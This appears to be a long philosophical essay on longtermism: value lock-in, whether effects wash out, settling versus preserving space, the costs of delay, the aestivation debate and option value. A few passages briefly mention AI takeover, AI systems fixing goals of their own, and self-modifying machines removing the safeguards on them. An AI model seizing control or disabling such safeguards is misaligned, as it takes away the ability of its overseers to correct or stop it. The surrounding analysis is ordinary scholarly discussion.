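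**Long lives.** MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and giving the copies every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Such a regime could have lasted until an outside force ended it. The historical evidence on how much ageing matters is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. Immortality would therefore entrench a ruler only if those other threats to his power were also removed.

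**Designed successors.** Parents and teachers can't choose exactly what the next generation will value, but the makers of AI systems might be able to choose what those systems value, and future parents might be able to choose what their children value. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably be designed to love their ruler. This power would be dangerous even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views take over. If morality advances in the same way, it would stop advancing once people could pass on their own values perfectly and did so.

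**Self-modification.** People may also learn to alter their own beliefs and desires directly. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and ordinary people might be pressured to prove their loyalty by making themselves permanently abhor an opposing view. Someone could also choose to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire, which would give them a reason not to remove it later. These choices would matter most if the people who made them held power for thousands of years.

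**Global hegemony.** A world government or a single dominant country would face no foreign competition. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be especially likely to entrench bad values. People who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator doesn't have to listen to anyone who disagrees. Dictatorship doesn't make lock-in certain, because a dictator could still decide to reflect carefully or give up power, but nobody else could ensure that they did.

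Lock-in might also occur with many independent powers, if territory were much easier to defend than to attack. On Earth this advantage has never lasted, because people eventually invented ways past defences such as castles and trenches. But MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that their first owners could keep them forever. Star systems could still change hands through trade, but whoever was rich or powerful when settlement began would have an outsized influence on who eventually owned them, whatever rule was used to divide them. This scenario depends on military technology that nobody has invented, and MacAskill offers it as a possibility rather than a prediction. If attackers turned out to have the advantage, the first division of the stars would matter much less.

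### How a short grip on power could become a long one

A ruler doesn't need all these technologies from the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only 10 years. They use those years to make themselves secure for another 20, use the 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the means to hold power permanently.

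Whether the process works depends on how the risk changes from one term to the next. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling during its first 10-year term. The table gives the chance that it survives through the year shown.

| Later terms | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length, same risk | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Each twice as long as the last, same risk per term | 48% | 17% | 6% |
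| Each twice as long, with half the risk | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the regime lasts surprisingly long but still falls eventually. It can avoid this only in the last row, where the risk shrinks so quickly that all the later risks together add little to the first few. A ruler who keeps improving his defences might achieve this, but might not if equally ingenious rivals keep improving their methods too.

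Entrenchment can also deepen over time. A group might begin by protecting only its own position and later fix particular laws, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal norms that gradually become much stricter. MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution may have already done something similar. Their liberal values have lasted for over 250 years, and AI systems might one day enforce a version of them around the world.

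The same process could help people who want to keep their options open. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a society might agree to a short period of reflection, find that it needs longer, and extend it. One reader objected that the two cases are not quite alike, because a ruler always wants power and so always has a reason to extend his rule, whereas people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue.

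### Whether the effects would wash out

MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* compares society to molten glass, which people can shape for a while before it sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls it contentious to claim that history follows this pattern. Many people also take history's constant change as evidence that nothing done today will still matter in a million years. MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot.

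The comparison shows that constant change now is compatible with stability later, but not that there is a stable state for history to settle into. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a better reason to expect one. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will eventually enter one. If that chance is one in a thousand each year, the chance of entering such a state is 63% within 1,000 years and 99.995% within 10,000. The argument fails if there are no such states, or if the yearly chance keeps falling towards zero. But a world in which lock-in had become permanently unlikely would already be stable in at least that respect.

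A small model shows how much depends on whether lock-in is possible. Suppose a society is either well or badly governed, and each century it has a 1% chance of switching from one to the other. A society that starts well governed has an advantage, but it shrinks by 2% a century, and after 100,000 years only about two parts in a billion remain. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each century that whatever system is in place becomes permanent. About 34% of the initial advantage then lasts forever. If that chance is only 0.1% a century, about 5% still lasts. Someone who wants to improve the far future therefore needs lock-in to be possible before the effects of her work fade, though it need not be imminent.

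Many who make the wash-out objection treat human extinction as an exception because it is permanent. MacAskill doubts that extinction is so exceptional. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees roughly an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were exactly one half, there would be a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation lives here. Someone who thinks all these civilisations would be equally good should count preventing extinction as only about a quarter as valuable as it first seems.

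He makes a similar point about AI. If AI systems took over, they would probably build a civilisation of their own, so the only reason to prevent this for the sake of the far future is a belief that theirs would be worse. Anyone who trusts that judgement accepts that people can say something about which lasting civilisations are better. Many sceptics are therefore inconsistent, but this doesn't prove them wrong about other efforts, because they could also become consistent by giving up their confidence about AI takeover.

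Another objection is that AI systems may not have clear, stable goals to preserve. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experiences can shift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that AI might be similar, which is why they rely heavily on resets and supervision. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI a chosen goal. They argue that if people never learn how, the likely result is a world ruled by AI with goals nobody chose, not a return to ordinary history. That would defeat human plans for lock-in, but the AI systems might then fix goals of their own.

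Some goals are also impossible to keep in full. An institution might want to stay in power, obey its people and never interfere with what they believe. If a new technology led the people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of those aims. A simple goal, or one that permits a lot of control, is easier to keep than a generous one, so the goals that last longest may not be the ones people would most want to preserve.

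Institutions also decay because the people who run them grow lazy, corrupt or ambitious. Replacing them with machines would remove this source of decay if the machines were loyal. Formation Research sees the resulting rigidity as the danger and has looked for ways to prevent it, such as building machines that restart regularly or slowly wear out. It concedes that a machine able to alter its own design could remove these safeguards.

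### MacAskill's estimate for this century

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with even odds, so the variance is 0.25. The variance would fall by a third, on average, if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settled which value the future will have. It would also fall by a third if this century were certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in either direction. The estimate is therefore compatible with a century that makes some futures much more probable but settles nothing for good, so it doesn't imply that lock-in is likely.

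The figure is MacAskill's personal judgement, and he gives no calculation. He starts from the prospect of AGI, which forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, on one definition, when he wrote in August 2025. He thinks AGI would more likely than not speed up technology and industry enormously. A country with a small lead could then soon become far stronger than all the others, and its rulers would want to protect themselves from new weapons and persuasive new ideologies. Longer lives would give them selfish reasons to keep power. As evidence that people try to entrench their values when they can, he cites the crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars in thirteenth-century France, and the purges under Stalin and Pol Pot.

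Those cases are good evidence about motive. The claim that rulers will soon be able to do what earlier rulers could not is weaker, because it depends on AGI, rapid growth and dominance by one group, or else defences that nobody can break. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never change, even if they changed their minds. But some people would have good reasons to want limited permanence, such as lasting protection for basic rights or a rule that nobody may ever ban criticism. Without any such protection, a society that kept all its options open could also leave open the possibility of a permanent tyranny.

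## Whether to convert the resources of space or leave them as they are

Settling other star systems could have some of the most lasting effects of anything a civilisation does. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first periods of settlement to capture nearly all the resources that anyone will ever be able to reach. If people later decided that they should have left most of those resources alone, they could stop expanding but couldn't restore the planets they had already dismantled.

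Most rival groups at least agree that more matter and energy would be useful, but this agreement fails when some people only want a galaxy to be left alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that, on some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as "an eternal nature preserve". Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than the barren rock it replaces will see an untouched galaxy as an enormous waste.

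### What a lifeless galaxy could become

On a total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, leaving a lifeless galaxy unused forgoes all the wellbeing it could have supported. On this view, converting it harms no one, because nobody lives there.

The possible gain is huge because life on Earth uses so little of the Sun's energy. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and very little of that powers animals' brains. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, adds that advanced computers could run copies of animal nervous systems on much less energy than the originals need. Engineers could then redesign those minds to feel as much pleasure as possible. He calls hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware that produces the most pain "dolorium".

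For a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain, the value of a settled galaxy is then roughly

(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

where H is the pleasure and D the pain that each joule produces. Ordinary human and animal lives would hardly affect the total. Shulman expects H and D to be equal. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a deadly injury costs an animal more offspring than one act of sex can gain it, but designers of artificial minds would not face that constraint. If he is right, settlement is good on this view as long as settlers make moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and even weak benevolence might be enough.

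A reader of Shulman's post objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain should be easier to produce than pleasure. Shulman replied that animals feel pain when their bodies malfunction because natural selection linked the two, and that artificial minds don't need that link. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises a more basic doubt, which is that on some Epicurean views pleasure can go no higher than the complete absence of pain. On these views, a mind could be perfectly content but never better than that, and no amount of hedonium could make up for any dolorium.

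Another reader doubted that settlers would make much hedonium or dolorium, because competition would favour groups that used their energy to expand. If powerful groups did want hedonium, rivals could threaten them with dolorium, so a future with a lot of one would probably contain more of the other.

Applying a total view also requires knowing which lives are good, and hedonists would disagree with objective-list theorists about hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on a critical-level view, where a life counts as good only above some positive level of wellbeing, a future full of happy but very short lives might be worse than nothing. An empty galaxy has zero value on every total view, so converting it could make things worse.

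But this is a better argument for learning more before converting a galaxy than for leaving it alone forever. Suppose a proposed kind of life has a 60% chance of being good, with a value of 1, a 30% chance of being bad, with a value of −1, and a 10% chance of being worth nothing. Creating it at once has an expected value of 0.3. Finding out first, and creating it only if it is good, has an expected value of 0.6. Leaving the galaxy alone forever has a value of 0.

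### The last man

Environmentalists can reply that a place may have value even if nobody benefits from it. In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last survivor of a worldwide collapse, who painlessly kills every animal and plant he can. Routley thought Western ethics rested on the principle that people may do what they like if they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The survivor obeys this principle, since no one else is left to harm, yet Routley thought his actions were clearly wrong.

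*The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) examines what the example proves. The example may show that the principle allows too much, but Routley's paper doesn't claim that trees have rights, or explicitly claim that living things have intrinsic value (value apart from their usefulness). Still, usefulness can't explain why the man acts wrongly, because nobody will ever need what he destroys. Routley tentatively suggested a ban on acts that would harm other people if they were there, but he wasn't satisfied with it. We may instead be condemning the man's character rather than measuring the value of what he destroys.

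The example also differs from the case of space in two ways. The last man kills living things, whereas most of the reachable universe is lifeless as far as anyone knows. He also destroys them for no purpose. It is easier to condemn a man who smashes Saturn's rings for fun than a society that turns them into homes for a trillion people.

An older thought experiment fits better. As Lamb recounts, in 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. A barren moon could have value of this kind. But Moore thought unseen beauty had negligible value compared with someone's awareness of beauty, and by 1942 he had come to think that nothing could be good unless somebody experienced something. Even on his original view, a planet with a few admirers would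 be better than an untouched one.

Some writers on the ethics of space think people have obligations to planets and moons themselves. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes proposals, modelled on the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty, to leave them as intact as possible and ideally to keep even robots away. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) discusses a milder plan for parks on Mars. Visitors would follow fixed routes, sterilise the outside of their suits and take their waste home.

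### Whether a million barren worlds matter more than one

Protecting Olympus Mons, the giant volcano on Mars, is much easier to defend than protecting every rock in 20 billion galaxies. Elvis and Milligan argue that concerns about integrity don't apply to the vast majority of asteroids, because these are nowhere near as unique as planets and moons.

If natural value comes from variety, a tiny reserve could protect nearly all of it. Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion barren worlds of 1,000 equally common kinds. A random sample of 10,000 worlds would include about 99.995% of the kinds, and settlers could have the other 99.99999% of the worlds.

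An environmentalist might answer that each world counts separately because it has its own history, but this leads to conclusions as extreme as any on the linear total view. Suppose each barren world is worth only a trillionth as much as the living Earth. At 100 billion worlds per galaxy, the worlds in all the galaxies within reach would together be worth two billion living Earths. It would also be right to let every forest on Earth die to save slightly more than a trillion barren worlds, which few environmentalists would accept.

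Surveys also suggest that people care more about particular places than about barren matter in general. Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting the Planet or Destroying the Universe?*, asked 4,819 people in 27 countries how they felt about mining in four remote places, and asked 559 Americans about one of three. The table shows average approval on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

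| Place to mine | 27 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 4.36 | 5.19 |
| The Moon | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Alaskan or Siberian tundra | not asked | 4.43 |
| The ocean floor | 3.44 | not asked |
| Antarctica | 3.22 | not asked |

The Americans approved less of mining the Moon than of mining the tundra, even though they had just read that nothing lives on the Moon. Those who saw nature as fragile were less willing to mine the Moon (a correlation of −0.32), but their views on mining asteroids did not differ significantly from other people's. *Is mining in space socially acceptable?* (2022), a news report on the research, suggests that people think of the Moon as pristine.

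These results are only rough evidence about settlement. Hornsey and colleagues recruited people online without quotas to match national populations, and asked them to imagine that the economic gains of mining were greater than the costs. According to the news report, mining in space is also very abstract for most people. The Conversation's *Most Americans support NASA but don't think it should prioritize sending people* describes a related Pew Research Center survey, but that survey is about NASA's priorities. Someone could want NASA to spend its money on other things and still hope that people will one day settle space.

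### Settlement as a source of suffering

People who care most about preventing suffering may want space to stay empty even if they see no value in barren rock. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a roughly 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. Life on a planet captures only a tiny part of its star's energy. Settlers who captured the rest could run vastly more minds, so total suffering would probably rise unless hardly any of those minds suffered.

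Settlers might introduce wild animals to other planets, where the animals would go hungry and eat one another as they do on Earth. Scientists might simulate evolution, or generals might simulate wars, in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain. Useful software might contain parts that suffer, and its owners might care more about profit than about the suffering.

Settlers could also reduce suffering. The philosopher David Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to help wild animals on other planets. Tomasik doubts that these missions would make up for the harm, because nobody has found any such animals and environmentalists would want people to leave the animals' habitats alone.

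His 70% is a personal estimate, and it deliberately leaves out happiness, which he agrees settlement would plausibly increase. Someone with a total view could therefore raise the figure to 100% and still support settlement. The two sides disagree about whether happiness in one place can make up for agony in another. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* compares settlement to the city in Ursula Le Guin's story, where the people's happiness depends on one child's misery, and calls even this comparison too charitable to settlement.

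Leaving space alone would not guarantee that it stayed empty, because aliens might settle it instead. In one of Tomasik's calculations, alien settlement has a value of −1, and human settlement has a value of −0.5 if compassionate people control it. If there is an even chance that they will lose control to something no kinder than the aliens, human settlement has an expected value of

½ × (−1) + ½ × (−0.5) = −0.75

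Leaving space alone has an expected value of −P, where P is the chance that aliens would then come, so human settlement is better only if P is greater than 75%. MacAskill roughly guessed that the chance of aliens coming was 50% in a related case, where no civilisation remained on Earth. If P is 50%, Tomasik's model favours leaving space alone.

Even so, Tomasik doesn't think people worried about suffering should try to stop settlement. He expects somebody to go ahead anyway, and those who develop the technology to end up with most of the power. He would rather see a moral trade, in which people worried about suffering support settlement in return for safeguards, such as a promise not to spread wildlife or run simulations that contain suffering. He thinks a good chance of preventing some of the suffering is worth more than a tiny chance of preventing it all.

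Others reject settlement more firmly. Peppiatt's book *The Case Against The Stars* concludes that nobody should begin any irreversible settlement now. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, accepts that planning should take the risk of suffering seriously. But it rejects Torres's picture of conflict among settlers, and warns that such doubts about settlement could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

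### When a small share is enough

People whose values have a low ceiling lose almost nothing by leaving most of space alone. In the earlier example, where each good star system closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling, twenty systems achieve 99.9999% of the maximum value.

Such people have no reason of their own to protect the rest unless they count harms separately. Suppose they do, and the most that harms can subtract equals the most that benefits can add. If one bad star system would bring harms halfway to that limit, settling more systems is a poor gamble. The twenty-first system could add only half a millionth of the maximum value but could subtract half of it. Settling it would be worthwhile only if the chance of its turning out badly were below about one in a million.

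The same ceiling has the more troubling consequence that if everyone in one of twenty-one flourishing star systems died, the loss would also be only half a millionth of the maximum. Someone who finds this unacceptable needs a higher ceiling, and leaving space alone would then mean forgoing more value.

### Using at most one-eighth

Elvis and Milligan propose a limit that doesn't depend on any of these theories of value. They argue that as long as economic growth is exponential, humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material. They mainly worry that people in the next few centuries could run out of new resources too suddenly to adapt.

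They assume growth of 3.5% a year, about the rate at which iron use has grown since the early Industrial Revolution. Resource use then doubles about every 20 years (ln 2 / ln 1.035). One-eighth becomes a quarter after 20 years, half after 40, and everything after 60. When people reached the one-eighth limit, seven-eighths of the solar system would still be untouched, and they might find it hard to believe that they had only 60 years left.

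The warning time depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Time from one-eighth to everything | Share in use 60 years before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 105 years | 30% |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 60 years | 13% |
| 5% | 14 years | 43 years | 5% |
| 10% | 7 years | 22 years | 0.3% |

Elvis and Milligan accept that reasonable people might choose a different limit. They reject a much lower limit because small errors in the estimated growth rate add up over many doublings, so the warning could come far too early and people might ignore it.

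Elvis and Milligan estimate that the asteroid belt contains about 10¹⁸ tonnes of iron. An eighth of that is still more than a million times the Earth's known reserves, or about 600,000 times without the four largest asteroids, which hold 60% of the metal. They expect people to reach the one-eighth limit in about 400 years, which in effect assumes that mining in space starts at today's world output. If mining started at 1,000 tonnes a year and grew at the same rate, reaching the limit would take about 850 years, but the last three doublings would still take only 60 years.

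Finding more material would not help much. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much as the asteroid belt, but that material would last only about another 60 years.

The weakest assumption is that growth will stay exponential throughout. As easy deposits ran out, prices would probably rise, and people would recycle more and use less. Elvis and Milligan agree that growth usually slows at some point, but they worry that it may not slow early enough, and that limits will be harder to agree on once powerful industries depend on breaking them.

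Although Elvis and Milligan call the remaining seven-eighths wilderness, they argue mainly for keeping its material usable later. They would let people reconsider the limit once the economy stopped growing exponentially. An environmentalist who wants to keep a moon in its natural state forever needs a different argument.

### Dividing space between reserves and settlers

Elvis and Milligan's limit covers only the solar system, but people could divide the reachable galaxies in a similar way. The table shows how well different groups would do if settlers used their galaxies in the way that is ideal according to the total view, apart from some suffering that grows in proportion to the number of galaxies settled.

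| Group and what it wants | One-eighth settled | Half settled | Seven-eighths settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view: as much wellbeing as possible | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Environmentalists who count every untouched world | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Environmentalists who value variety | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Suffering-focused view: share of suffering avoided | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
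| Low ceiling on value | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

People who value variety, or whose values have a low ceiling, can accept almost any division. An environmentalist who loves particular places is also easy to satisfy. Keeping the whole solar system except the Earth in its natural state would leave people who hold the total view with all but about one part in 10²² of the reachable resources, if settlers could launch their ships from somewhere else.

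Safeguards could prevent more suffering than reserves could. If settlers took seven-eighths of the galaxies but cut the suffering in each by 90%, there would be less suffering in total than if they took one-eighth without safeguards. People who hold the total view would still get most of what they want. But environmentalists who value every untouched world can't make a similar bargain, because settlers can't use a world and leave it untouched.

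Environmentalists and people worried about suffering might work together to protect barren worlds, but they would disagree about any planet found to have wild animals.

A reserve also needs protection for as long as anyone can reach it, and one successful invasion can end it. If the chance of that were 1% a century, a reserve would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000. Elvis and Milligan doubt that any central authority could control the whole solar system in the long run, so they prefer continuing negotiation, in which heavier use of one area requires restraint in another. They give the example of the Belovezhskaya pushcha, an ancient European forest that survived the twentieth century because Soviet rulers could override everyone who wanted to exploit it. Now that those rulers are gone, much of the forest is at risk.

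Negotiation might work among neighbours who can see what the others do, but it would be much harder between galaxies. A reserve in another galaxy might need machines to guard it for billions of years. The strictest conservationists would then have to allow some machines into the wilderness to keep everyone else out, and trust that whoever controlled them would never want to settle it.

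## When to commit resources: what waiting costs and what it buys

People could leave a galaxy alone for 10,000 years before deciding whether to preserve it forever or use it. An environmentalist who wants it to stay in its natural state would be content with that, and so would a utilitarian who wants to fill it with happy people but isn't yet sure which lives are happiest.

People can claim, convert and use up a resource at three very different times. They could send machines to guard a star soon, build collectors around it a million years later and use the energy long after that. An argument for reaching the stars quickly therefore doesn't always justify converting them quickly.

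### Lives forgone and lives at risk

The best-known estimate of the losses from delay comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, contains 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that advanced technology could use the resources of one star to perform 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second.

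Even if simulated minds are impossible, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second, assuming each star could support 10 billion biological people. An earlier estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković was far higher, at 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but it assumed that people could use all the order the supercluster is losing.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these figures seem to imply that bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might speed up settlement by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses only 1% of them. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk that humanity dies out, or permanently loses most of its potential, is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million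 years.

The argument holds on many moral views besides utilitarianism. It assumes only that a happy life counts for no less when many others exist, and that no life counts for less because it comes later. Bostrom thinks the argument could still hold if both assumptions were relaxed somewhat.

The case for putting safety before speed is much weaker for someone who thinks we have duties only to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If none of these people will live to see the stars settled, extinction is bad for them because it takes about 40 years from each life, which makes it comparable to poverty and disease. But if they have a 1% chance of living long enough to share in the resources, they might gain billions of years of life, and every delay makes them more likely to die of old age first. On this view, speed matters as well as safety, and neither automatically takes priority.

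The number of lives per second is also a slightly odd measure of loss. It is the rate at which a settled supercluster could support people, and starting a second later loses that many lives only if the end date stays the same. If people could store the resources perfectly, they could start and finish later without losing any lives, so the real loss from waiting is whatever resources disappear in the meantime.

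### What disappears in the meantime

The expansion of space is carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that about three become unreachable every year, which amounts to thousands of stars a second. But three galaxies are only about one part in 5 billion of what people could reach, so at that rate it takes 50 million years to lose 1%. A delay of a billion years would put about 20% out of reach, and after 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would still be reachable. These percentages are much the same for ships travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

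A small improvement can be worth a very long wait. Because the volume that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed, ships that are 1% faster reach about 3% more galaxies, enough to make up for roughly 150 million years of delay. This is why Ord (2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste" in *The precipice*.

Patience on this scale makes sense only for people who hardly discount later benefits. If value loses just 0.1% of its weight with each year that passes, the loss from discounting over a year's delay is five million times the loss of the three galaxies.

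Stars also burn their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light. The Sun turns about four million tonnes of matter into energy every second. A star like it shines for around 10 billion years, so leaving it alone for a million years wastes about a ten-thousandth of its lifetime output. People could save the fuel for later only by altering the star so that it stops burning, perhaps by taking it apart.

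How much people lose by waiting depends on what else they could do with the star. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star turns about 0.07% of its mass into energy over its whole life, which is about 1% of what people could get by feeding the same mass into black holes. If they can use only starlight, they lose a much larger share of their usable energy by waiting, though still very little over thousands of years.

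### Whether a colder universe is worth waiting for

Waiting might even be profitable. Sandberg and colleagues point out that computing should become far cheaper as the universe cools. By Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

E = kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Computers can in theory avoid this cost for most operations by making every step reversible. But they still have to correct errors and clear memory, and both involve erasing bits.

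The coldest place to release the waste heat is usually the sky. Faint radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps the sky at 2.7 kelvins today, and that temperature falls as space expands. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Time from now | Temperature of the sky (kelvins) | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.7 | 4 × 10²² |
| A few hundred billion years | 10⁻⁸ | 10³¹ |
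| 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 4 × 10⁵² |

The temperature stops falling after the last row, so a civilisation would have no reason to wait longer. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that by then the mass of the Earth alone could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

They admit that nobody could use all of this gain. At the lowest temperature, a computer would need about 100 quadrillion years to cool down after erasing a single bit. The middle row is more realistic, because below about 10⁻⁸ kelvins quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. Even there, each joule supports almost 300 million times as much computation as it does now.

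The aestivation hypothesis is a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox. Old civilisations may be "aestivating", as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. They would have expanded first, to secure their raw materials, and then gone quiet. The hypothesis therefore implies that it is better to claim resources early and spend them late. It also assumes that a civilisation can hold its territory against rivals for hundreds of billions of years and stop its own members from spending early.

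*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) replies that the temperature of the sky matters only if the waste heat has to go there. Erasing a bit moves entropy (disorder) out of a computer's memory, and any system below its maximum entropy can absorb it. The universe is full of such systems, because hot stars sit beside cold planets and gas.

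Take an invented example. A civilisation owns two identical blocks of rock, one at 400 kelvins and one at 100, and seals them off from the sky. Heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one drives an engine that clears memory and puts the disorder into the cold block. The process ends when both blocks are at 250 kelvins. If C is the heat capacity of each block, the number of bits erased is at most

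N = C / (k ln 2) × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 0.64 C / k

The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this formula, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. It also loses nothing by going ahead, because once the blocks have reached the same temperature, it can still wait for a colder sky and then use the difference between the warm rock and the sky.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation should wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference within it. They add that the same reasoning applies to any activity that uses up order, including galaxy-scale art projects. They admit that their model of the sky is crude, and they are unsure whether even the late reward would remain in a more realistic one.

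Their argument seems to settle the main point, because it relies only on standard thermodynamics. It also reverses the practical advice to wait. Every star shining today releases its disorder at a wastefully high temperature, so anyone trying to get as much computing as possible would want to control matter sooner. There is therefore no good physical reason to leave resources alone, though very little is lost by doing so. A better reason to wait is that people may learn how best to use the resources.

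### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop wild land when nobody can undo the development and its benefits are uncertain. People who wait can still build if they learn that the benefits are large. Building now therefore has a hidden drawback, because it gives up the chance to act on what people learn later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this drawback exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

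The last section's example was a new kind of life that might be good or bad. Creating it at once was worth 0.3 and finding out first was worth 0.6, so the option value was 0.3. The example assumed that people could wait without losing anything and would then know for certain whether the new life was good. In practice, they lose some resources while they wait, may lose control of the decision, and may learn less than they hoped.

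Suppose that people who commit their resources now have a chance q₁ of using them well, and that after waiting their chance would be q₂. Count a good use as 1 and anything else as 0. Waiting then pays if

q₂ × (1 − loss) × (1 − r) > q₁

where "loss" is the share of resources that disappears in the meantime and r is the risk of losing the choice altogether, through extinction, conquest or a rival who settles first. If reflection would raise the chance of good use from 10% to 12% and the loss is negligible, waiting pays as long as r is below 1 − 0.10/0.12, or about 17%.

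That risk covers the whole wait, so the longer people wait, the less risk they can tolerate in any one century. The table uses the same two chances and Ord's rate for the loss of galaxies.

| Length of the wait | Galaxies lost | Highest risk per century at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 17% |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.18% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.0018% |
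| 1 billion years | 20% | waiting never pays |

The galaxies hardly matter until the last row. For shorter waits, whether waiting is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how safe people are in the meantime. If natural disasters were the only danger, and the risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, as Ord has estimated, waiting would be worthwhile for up to about 180,000 years. Wars, dangerous technologies and rivals would make that period much shorter.

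The threshold also depends on who gets the resources if the original decision-makers lose them. The formula assumes that the new owners would produce nothing of value. If they would still have an 8% chance of using the resources well, waiting would be better at any risk of loss below 50%. If they would instead do a tenth as much harm as a good use does good, the threshold would fall to about 9%.

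A risk should count as a reason to commit resources early only if waiting increases it. A civilisation that settles other stars can still be conquered or corrupted, and if those dangers are just as great without settlement, they are no reason to hurry. Settlement does reduce some dangers, since no single asteroid can destroy a hundred star systems. But people could settle a few nearby systems for safety and decide later what to do with the rest of the universe.

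A low chance of success today makes waiting more attractive. If people now have a 1% chance of using the resources well and reflection would double it, they can accept up to a 50% risk of losing the choice. If near-best futures are a very small target, the chance today is probably low. But waiting is not guaranteed to raise it. A society might learn a lot about ethics and still give the decision to someone who ignores what it learned, or its values might get worse.

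People can also keep part of the choice open after they set off. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation that must fix its plans before its ships leave might hedge by making sure later settlers could still act on a different theory of value.

### A long reflection and its critics

Ord's own plan in *The Precipice* follows the logic of the table by putting safety before reflection. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then spend a long time working out what it wants, and only then set about achieving its potential. He calls the middle stage the "long reflection". People would need to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before taking any bold step that might be irreversible, such as settling space or redesigning human biology.

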